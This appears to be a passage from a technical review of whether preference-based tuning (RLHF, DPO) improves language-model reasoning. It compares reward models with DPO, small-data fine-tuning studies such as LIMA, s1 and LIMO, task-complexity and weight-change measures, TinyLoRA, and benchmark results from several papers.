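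A bigger weakness is that both answers in every pair were correct, and it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers. Backtracking should win when the direct answer is wrong, but the test left those pairs out. It reproduces queries 1 and 2 of the election but not query 3, so it can't show which strategy would win overall. No model was trained on the resulting labels either.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

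One reply is that real labellers make mistakes, and how often they make them indicates how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers rarely misjudge a large difference in quality but often misjudge a small one. In the election, such labellers would prefer the direct answer to the backtracking one only 52% of the time on queries 1 and 2, where the gap is 0.1. On query 3, where the gap is 0.8, they would prefer backtracking 69% of the time. With these errors, backtracking wins 59% of its comparisons averaged over all queries and opponents, compared with 52% for the direct strategy and 40% for the specialist, so the Borda count now picks the right strategy.

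Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turned this idea into a general method. Their algorithm compares a new attempt many times with one fixed attempt, averages the results and uses the noise formula to convert that average into a score. It asks for human comparisons only when the remaining candidate reward functions would score the attempt differently. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many attempts the reinforcement learning needs. However, the learner has to know the noise formula. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the formula is unknown or if labellers never make mistakes.

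Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise is informative about reasoning in practice. They also show that the worst-case loss depends on the exact formula. In another version of Bradley-Terry, the chance of winning depends on the ratio of two utilities, so utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same labels as 0.09 and 0.03. A learner therefore cannot tell which queries matter most, and the worst-case loss grows with $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$.

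*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) raises a simpler problem, which is that the frequency of a preference may not show how much an improvement matters. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preferences come out near 100%, so judged by frequency, the two improvements look equally important. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but the result then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

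The other reply is to collect some scores. Whitfill and Slocum showed labellers more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The labellers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing between them. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The test favoured the first model, which had trained on the kind of data it was predicting, but it does show that the amounts were more than noise. The pairs came from general chatbot conversations, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

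Voting theory gives an idea of how many scores would be needed. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections with $m$ candidates in which the organiser knows each voter's ranking and can also ask how much the voter values a few of the candidates. The method searches down a voter's ranking for the point where the value drops below a set fraction of the top choice's value, then treats the candidates above that point as roughly equal. With about $\log^2 m$ value questions per voter, the loss stays below a constant however many candidates there are, even if the answers are wrong by a constant factor. Questions such as "is this at least twice as good as that?" also work if each voter's values add up to one.

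Zhao and colleagues cite this as their most promising remedy. The number of questions is small compared with the number of circuits, but it applies to each voter. The voters in their analogy are queries, so the theorem, taken literally, would require some scored answers for every query. A sample of queries would probably be enough in practice, though the theorem does not cover that.

Two cheaper remedies work in the three-query example. Labellers could declare a tie unless one answer is much better. If they ignore gaps of up to 0.2 and split the points for ties, backtracking gets 4.5 points, the direct strategy 3 and the specialist 1.5. A program that marks answers right or wrong would also choose backtracking, which gets three answers right, while the direct strategy gets two and the specialist one. RLVR has this advantage regardless of the amount of data, because "correct" means the same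 thing on every problem.

### Why a reward model helps without adding information

What a model learns from preference labels depends on the training method as well as the limits of the labels. RLHF often works better than DPO on the same preference data. This is odd, because the reward model used in RLHF can lose information from the data but cannot add human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods should give the same result under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions.

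They then tested for the difference in practice by training Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise online posts. One group trained directly on the preference pairs with DPO. For the other group, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Everything else was the same, including the starting model and the training algorithm. The second method did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for new summaries made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the extra samples themselves caused the improvement.

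Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. A policy, the rule that chooses each move, has to pick the right direction at every junction. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, a small preference dataset may be enough to train a good checker but not a good solver. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find answers that the checker scores highly. In effect, it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

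Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as easy as judging. The reward model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. In another test, they scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference text, and a model that knows the text can write it out. The advantage disappeared. These are good tests because the explanation predicted both results, but they cover only summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, which would include much multi-step reasoning, but they did not test this.

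*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) disputes part of this account. DPO also produces a checker of sorts, which scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since tuning began. The paper proves that a model can learn to judge answers this way without learning to produce them, so having to learn both can't explain why this checker is less accurate. The score can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that factor is 7.4, so a model could judge every answer correctly while its chance of writing a correct one rose from one in a billion to about seven in a billion.

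They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After DPO-style training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a one-billion-parameter model distinguished the two 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%. It never produced a valid route, even for networks it had trained on. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of DPO's scores to their dependence on exact wording. The scores were less reliable when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but at least as reliable as a separate reward model's when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

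This does not refute the search part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since a simple checker could still narrow the search for good policies. The Hamiltonian experiment is perhaps more important than the dispute for the question of reasoning, because the model learned from preference pairs to recognise solutions to a hard problem but did not learn to solve it at all.

### How many comparisons RLHF and DPO need

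Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, calculate how much data a separate reward model can save. In their constructed task, the model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. A reward model can learn this part on its own. DPO has to fold in something else, because the probability it gives the first token must also reflect how well the answer is likely to continue, given the habits of the starting model. That can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the errors are

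$$\text{reward model: at most about }\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad \text{DPO: at least about }\frac{d}{n}$$

When $k$ of $d$ features matter, reaching a fixed error takes on the order of $k\log d$ comparisons for the reward model and on the order of $d$ for DPO. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the reward model needs roughly 90 comparisons and DPO needs 10,000, ignoring constants. The two error bounds shrink at different rates, so the proven advantage disappears at around a million comparisons in this example. The advantage also requires a method of fitting the reward model that favours solutions with few features, and it assumes that the reward for the second token is already known.

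Shi and colleagues show that with unlimited data, DPO can also outperform RLHF, and never does worse, if the reward model is too limited to represent what people want and the language model is not. This could matter when developers pair a large language model with a much smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With limited data, in experiments on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a separate reward model scored answers more accurately than DPO's implicit scores did as the training set shrank from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, both for general quality and for safety.

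None of these experiments involved reasoning, so the reduction in data may not extend to it. To give the wrong solution to Beth's cookie problem a lower score, a reward model has to detect that the solution treats a dozen as ten. If pretraining has already given it a feature that responds to such errors, a small number of comparisons could teach it to use that feature in scoring. Without one, it would have to learn the arithmetic from the comparisons as well, and the estimate of 90 would no longer apply.

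## How few examples, bits and weight changes a pretrained model needs

How much a preference dataset can achieve depends on how much the model still has to learn after pretraining. Researchers have studied this by looking for the smallest adjustment that turns a pretrained model into a good problem solver, measured in training examples, bits, distance the weights move or number of adjustable parameters. By each measure, a very small adjustment can make a large difference. However, most of these studies trained on demonstrations or checked answers rather than human preferences, so they don't show that training on preference labels would produce the same adjustment.

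### A thousand demonstrations

The early evidence came from LIMA, a 2023 model used to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, 65% of the time. These ratings measured which answers people liked, so they are weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

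Two projects in 2025 tried a similar approach on hard mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace (the full working that leads to an answer) for each. They picked 1,000 difficult and varied examples and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the model solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 after. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it keep working by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

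An AI grader marked only 53.6% of the traces correct, so the model probably gained more from learning to work at length and check its steps than from the solutions themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that fine-tuning activated it. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later s1.1 models used traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 instead of Gemini's.

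In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples selected from tens of millions of problems. The solutions came from official answers, human experts and several AI models, including R1. The researchers filtered them for correctness and favoured those with clear structure and frequent checks. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. The starting AIME score is ten points lower than in s1 for the same model. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues took one, and scores on a 30-problem test are noisy.

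The best evidence that pretraining mattered comes from a repeat of the LIMO experiment on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters but worse pretraining data, particularly for mathematics and code. After the same fine-tuning, it scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on the MATH subset, so the same 817 examples helped the newer model far more. Alibaba had also tuned the two models differently after pretraining, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

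A thousand traces contain far more information than a thousand preference labels, which hold at most 125 bytes. If each trace has 5,000 tokens and each token carries one bit, the traces hold about 625 kilobytes. The traces in s1, and some of those in LIMO, also came from models that were much better at reasoning than the one being trained. These results show that brief training on such traces can be enough, but a labeller who picks the better of two weak answers provides much less information and no stronger reasoning to imitate.

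### When more examples keep helping

A model may benefit from more than a thousand examples. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, their model solved 16 AIME problems instead of 15, but their confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better, so the test could easily have missed a large benefit. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model learned from 800,000 examples and scored 72.6%, although it also had a different teacher.

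Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the effect of quantity more directly. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. The tasks included mathematics, coding and "multi-hop" questions, which require one fact to find the next. To name the father of the singer behind Spotify's biggest song of 2023, for example, a model must first work out who the singer is. Scores followed a power law,

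$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. This can't go on forever, because scores stop at 100%, but it described the results well over the range they tested.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. On both mathematics and multi-hop questions, formatting had largely settled after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the dataset grew. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning only teaches style. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates reasoning, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in single answers may only have become more reliable. Wrong answers to school mathematics problems also nearly always contain a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so the fall in these mistakes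 partly just reflects the higher scores.

One of their comparisons is more relevant to preference labels than to demonstrations. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K model scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. Training on those judgements would have rewarded the style of a model that got 85% of the problems wrong. Human labellers might have been more careful, and on multi-hop questions GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. In a later summary of this research, Raghavendra also wrote that preference tuning gives a weaker signal per example.

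The two sets of results are compatible. Raghavendra and colleagues mostly started from weaker base models and used short solutions, while s1 and LIMO started from a strong model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned. In both cases a few hundred examples brought a large gain, and whether more would help depended on how good the starting model was and how high the target was.

### Task complexity

Counting examples is a crude measure, since one example may be a sentence and another several pages. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits instead. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a language model for free, the definition becomes

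$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\ \{\,\mathrm{len}(P)\;:\;\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ a program $P$ with access to them. For GSM8K and a target of 90%, $C(T_\delta)$ without a model is presumably enormous, because the program would have to include everything it needs to understand English and plan a solution. With a good model, the program might need only a short instruction. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

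The researchers used three kinds of program, and each has its own way of turning an adjustment into bits.

- A program can contain training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them. The model itself compresses the examples: a token to which it gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. Text that the model could nearly have written itself is therefore cheap.
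- A program can contain an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters added to the frozen model. Each normally costs 16 bits, though one method learns to store them more coarsely. The data that trained the adapter costs nothing, because the finished program no longer needs it.
- A program can contain a prompt with instructions or worked examples. The model compresses this text in the same way as training examples and its parameters stay as they are.

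The Python script adds between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits. Standard software libraries are free.

Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes). Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest successful programs were usually prompts. The script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits, so the prompt's text may have been only about 650 bits. Some of the gain probably comes from format, since a base model may not work through the problem and then stop unless prompted to. But no prompt of that length could teach arithmetic to a model that had never learned it.

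Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran their methods on an Olmo3-7B with randomly initialised parameters, using up to 395,000 worked problems for training. The best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same model after pretraining. At this scale, fine-tuning data alone evidently cannot produce even school-level reasoning. This is strong evidence that pretraining is necessary, but it leaves open whether later tuning can add to what a model learns in pretraining.

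The 4,358 bits measure the length of the finished program, not the search for it. The researchers tried many prompts, datasets and settings and kept the programs with the best balance of length and score, so the small number of bits doesn't mean the program was easy to find.

Post-training greatly reduced the number of bits needed to perform well. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. For SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program for the pretrained SmolLM3 reached the higher score, even by replacing all its parameters.

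This apparent new ability followed a lot of further training. After the first stage of pretraining, SmolLM3 went through another 3.2 trillion tokens of next-token prediction and then 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included GSM8K training problems or material based on them. They also tested translation and a logic task, partly to get around this problem.

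All their figures are also only upper bounds, since no general method can find the shortest program for every task and a shorter one may exist. Because they cannot measure a task's complexity without a model, they also cannot calculate how many bits pretraining saved.

### Two disputes about "superficial"

Raghavendra and colleagues argued that the hypothesis must be wrong if scores keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their definition to reply that a high target score can require far more information than a moderate one. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with half a kilobyte and 78.4% with about 150 kilobytes, and even much larger programs brought little further improvement. A model can therefore gain most of its score from a tiny adjustment and still benefit from more data.

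This resolves the apparent contradiction but also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a program can be before the adjustment stops being superficial, and they say they see no principled way to choose one.

The other dispute concerns an experiment in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat. Meta had tuned the chat model on demonstrations and human preferences, so this is one of the few studies here in which human preferences played a part. The researchers froze all of the base model except its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model's probabilities. This training could change which words the model chose but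 not how its earlier layers processed the problem.

| Llama 2 version | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered all of the chat model's improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, but on average only 58% of its improvement on GSM8K. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning changes more than style when a task requires reasoning.

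Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that training only the output layer is a poor way to look for a small adjustment. On Olmo3-7B, this method gave them long programs and low scores. They also see no reason to limit "superficial" knowledge to what the output layer can reach.

Chen and colleagues use the word to describe how deep in the network the change has to go, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it to describe how much information it takes to specify the change. A short prompt can affect every layer, and a new output layer can contain over a hundred million numbers without affecting any layer before it. So the missing 42% shows that the chat model's arithmetic depends on changes inside the network, but not that those changes were large or created a new ability. Nor does it show that preference training caused them, since Meta also trained the model on demonstrations.

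### How far the weights move

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares the weights of several open models before and after each stage of training. It measures how far the weights moved by dividing the size of the change by the size of the original weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. The two stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third, whereas DPO moved them by roughly a thousandth or less.

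DPO's small change still affected the model's behaviour. To compare the effects, Shiromani defines the leverage of a change as its effect on the model's predictions divided by the effect of a random change of the same size:

$$\rho=\frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})},\qquad c(\Delta)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)\big]}{\big(\lVert\Delta\rVert/\lVert\theta_0\rVert\big)^2}$$

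Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $\theta_0$ is the weights before it. At each position $t$ in a sample of text, $J_t\Delta$ approximates how the change shifts the model's score for every possible next token, and $p_t$ is the model's original next-token probabilities. The formula uses the variance of these shifts because raising every token's score by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged. The numerator approximates the KL divergence between the model before and after the change, which the KL penalty limits in RLHF. Dividing by the squared distance gives the effect per unit of movement. A leverage of 1 means the change had no more effect than a random one.

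The table gives results for Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, an open chat model from Hugging Face.

| Stage | Distance moved, as % of the weights' size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining | 37 to 38 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15 to 16 | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| RLVR directly from the base model | 0.06 to 0.15 | 388 to 1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | 0.07 to 0.11 | 410 to 665 |
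| DPO | 0.04 to 0.14 | 378 to 22,570 |

DPO therefore had hundreds or thousands of times as much effect as a random change of the same size, but its total effect may still have been modest. If a random change of a given size has the same effect before each stage, a stage's total effect is proportional to its leverage times the squared distance. For Olmo 3 Instruct, this product is about 30 times larger for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. This estimate is rough because the approximation becomes inaccurate for changes as large as those in supervised fine-tuning.

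Much of the difference in leverage also comes from how far each stage moves the weights. In most of Shiromani's controlled runs of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, leverage fell as the weights moved further from their starting point. When both methods had moved a small Qwen model's weights by about a thousandth, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning. DPO stops early, when each unit of movement seems to have the most effect.

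Leverage also depends on the training settings, so it doesn't measure how much the labels taught the model. Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using its 378,301 preference pairs, and matched the original's distance to within 1% and its leverage to within 4%. A simpler DPO recipe from the same starting point gave about a fifth of the leverage. Most of this gap came from the combination of a different loss function and a larger batch size, while the choice of preference data accounted for about a factor of two.

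Rounding can also make a change look smaller than it was. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot record very small changes, and 26% to 79% of the stored weights in the DPO and RLVR models with seven or eight billion parameters were identical before and after the stage. In the OLMo 2 repeat, however, rounding changed the leverage by only about 3%. The larger problem for judging reasoning is that leverage measures how much predictions change on a sample of text, not whether they improve. A small change could switch on an unused ability or just make every answer longer.

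### Training 13 parameters

The most extreme result comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of adapter that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even the smallest LoRA adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

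$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ are computed from $W$ and represent its strongest directions. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which all the layers can share. Aghajanyan and colleagues had used a similar method to measure intrinsic dimension on sentence classification. Morris and colleagues applied theirs to mathematics problems, training with RLVR.

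They report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. The table shows their results from training on harder problems.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH subset | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
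| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training only 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from training all of them. Training 196, one for each weight matrix in this model, produced 87%.

The starting score for GSM8K is 88.2% in this table but 76% in the headline result, for a model with the same name. Morris and colleagues took the higher figure from another research group. If it is the fairer baseline, 13 parameters added about 4 points on GSM8K rather than 15, and the rest came from differences in how each group ran the test. The gains on MATH and AIME are better evidence than the gain on GSM8K.

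As with task complexity, a small adjustment can still take a lot of data to find. In the GSM8K experiment, the model trained on 7,500 problems three times and wrote four answers to each problem every time. Setting just 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits in total, therefore took 90,000 checked answers.

Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, much as Aghajanyan and colleagues had found with older models. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) has since reimplemented TinyLoRA to compare it with larger adapters. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that their result may not carry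 over to subjects such as science or creative writing.

One theory they offer is that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. In their training runs on harder problems, adapters with more parameters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards. If the theory is right, training elicited knowledge the model already had, but they did not test this directly.

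Their explanation for the poor results of supervised fine-tuning is similar to Millidge's account of why reinforcement learning is efficient. A demonstration doesn't show which details matter, so the model has to learn all of them, and 13 parameters can't store that much. In RLVR, the model writes many answers to the same problem, and features unrelated to correctness average out because they appear equally often in right and wrong answers. This reasoning applies less well to preference labels because labellers also reward tone, length and format. Those features would not average out, and a very small adapter might learn them instead of better reasoning.

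## Experiments that train on preferences and test reasoning

Few experiments that train on preferences and then test reasoning rely on human labels alone. In some, an AI judge picks the better answer. In others, the researchers use an answer key or assume that the larger of two models wrote the better answer. The training method can be the same in all these cases, so a gain from "preference tuning" may not come from human preferences at all.

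### Human and AI preferences on the same model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison. It applied DPO separately with 14 preference datasets to Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning score averages GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks. The starting model scored 47.8. The table gives the results for ten of the datasets.

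| Dataset | Who chose the better answer | Pairs | Reasoning score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People | 158,530 | 46.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 47.6 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 |
| PRM800K (steps of maths solutions) | People | 6,949 | 49.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.4 |
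| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 46.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 47.7 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | AI | 60,908 | 50.9 |

Training on the six human-labelled datasets gave an average score of 48.7, less than one point above the starting model. More labels did not help, since the largest of the six gave the lowest score. The AI-labelled datasets gave an average of 48.3. By comparison, the earlier supervised fine-tuning had raised the score from 37.0 to 47.8.

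Truthfulness and instruction following improved much more, by 12.7 and 8.6 points with the best dataset, while factual knowledge hardly changed. Ivison and colleagues conclude that existing preference data mainly improves chat-related abilities and style.

Even the small differences in reasoning may be partly noise. Every GSM8K score in their tables is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. On a test that small, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points.

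Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, using the same preference pairs for both. PPO's reasoning score was 1.3 points higher on average across five datasets, but on the two human-labelled datasets both methods averaged 48.9. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their working on a mathematics problem when they had no example to follow. They suggest this may explain the improvement, in which case PPO elicited an ability the models already had.

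The largest gains came from better reward models. With UltraFeedback's AI labels, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 53% with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and to 58% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Both reward models used the same labels, so the extra five points, if they are more than noise, came from what the larger model had learned before training on those labels. The best result, 62%, came from combining the 70-billion-parameter reward model with PPO training on the questions, but not the answers, from GSM8K's training set.

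Training the 70-billion-parameter reward model on more data, including three human-labelled datasets, reduced the GSM8K score from 58% to 51.5%. One of those datasets, PRM800K, covers mathematics. The researchers suspect that noisy StackExchange data caused some of the drop, so this doesn't show that the human labels lowered the score.

Preference training also improved reasoning less when the starting model was better. Llama 3 8B scored 58.6 on reasoning after the same supervised fine-tuning. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered this to 56.2, and PPO with an eight-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 57.0. Only PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the score, to 60.8.

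### Larger models and more training

In a study of RLHF, Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The reward model learned from preference pairs only for general chat, which was about 40% of the data. For the rest, which was mathematics and code, it learned from labels that marked each solution correct or incorrect. The paper does not report the number of human labels.

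The table shows how PPO after supervised fine-tuning changed the benchmark scores of GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge.

| Test | Before PPO | PPO, 9-billion reward model | PPO, 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
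| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

These gains came early in training. Results on MATH and LiveCodeBench soon levelled off, even though over 200,000 training prompts were available and the reward model's scores kept rising throughout. Having the model write 16 answers to each prompt instead of four added less than a point to the average score on the five tests.

With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank with model size when the reward model was larger, which weakens one possible explanation, that a 32-billion-parameter reward model misses the mistakes of a 200-billion-parameter model. The pattern fits the view that better pretraining leaves less for RLHF to elicit, but it could also arise because larger models start with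 higher scores and have fewer easy mistakes left to correct.

The study can't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the correctness labels, but there are hints that the correctness labels mattered more for reasoning. A larger reward model helped on the reasoning tests, where answers are right or wrong. The smaller one did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in human preferences. In a separate mathematics test, reward models became steadily better at picking correct solutions as the number of different training problems grew towards 11,000.

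### Written-out thinking with a preference reward

Newer reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers usually train them to do this with RLVR. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a preference reward model instead. The model writes its thinking and then an answer, and the reward model scores only the answer. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests, and for each model that thinks before answering, they trained a matching model that doesn't.

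They used Skywork-v1, a public reward model with eight billion parameters. They say the method uses reward models trained on human preferences, but Skywork's training data also included AI judgements.

After this training, the thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B's chat score rose from −1.6 to 38.1 on WildBench, which compares answers to real user requests with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100. The best model, which started from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, also changed how it planned. Before training, it tended to write an outline and fill it in. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan.

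The researchers trained copies of the same Llama model on chat requests scored with the preference reward, on 8,172 mathematics problems whose answers were checked, or on a mixture of the two.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | MATH subset, no thinking | MATH subset, with thinking | WildBench, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 18.8% | −1.6 |
| Chat with preference reward | 18.8% | 19.4% | 38.1 |
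| Half chat, half mathematics | 21.4% | 24.0% | 33.2 |
| Mathematics with answer checking | 21.5% | 24.7% | −1.8 |

For the thinking model, the preference reward added 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, and the answer-checking reward added 5.9. Each reward improved the skill it measured but did little for the other. The prompts also differed, so part of the gap may reflect practice on mathematics.

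The model without thinking gained 5.8 points from chat training alone, matching the thinking model's score before any reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that the preference reward was higher for fuller answers, which contain more working.

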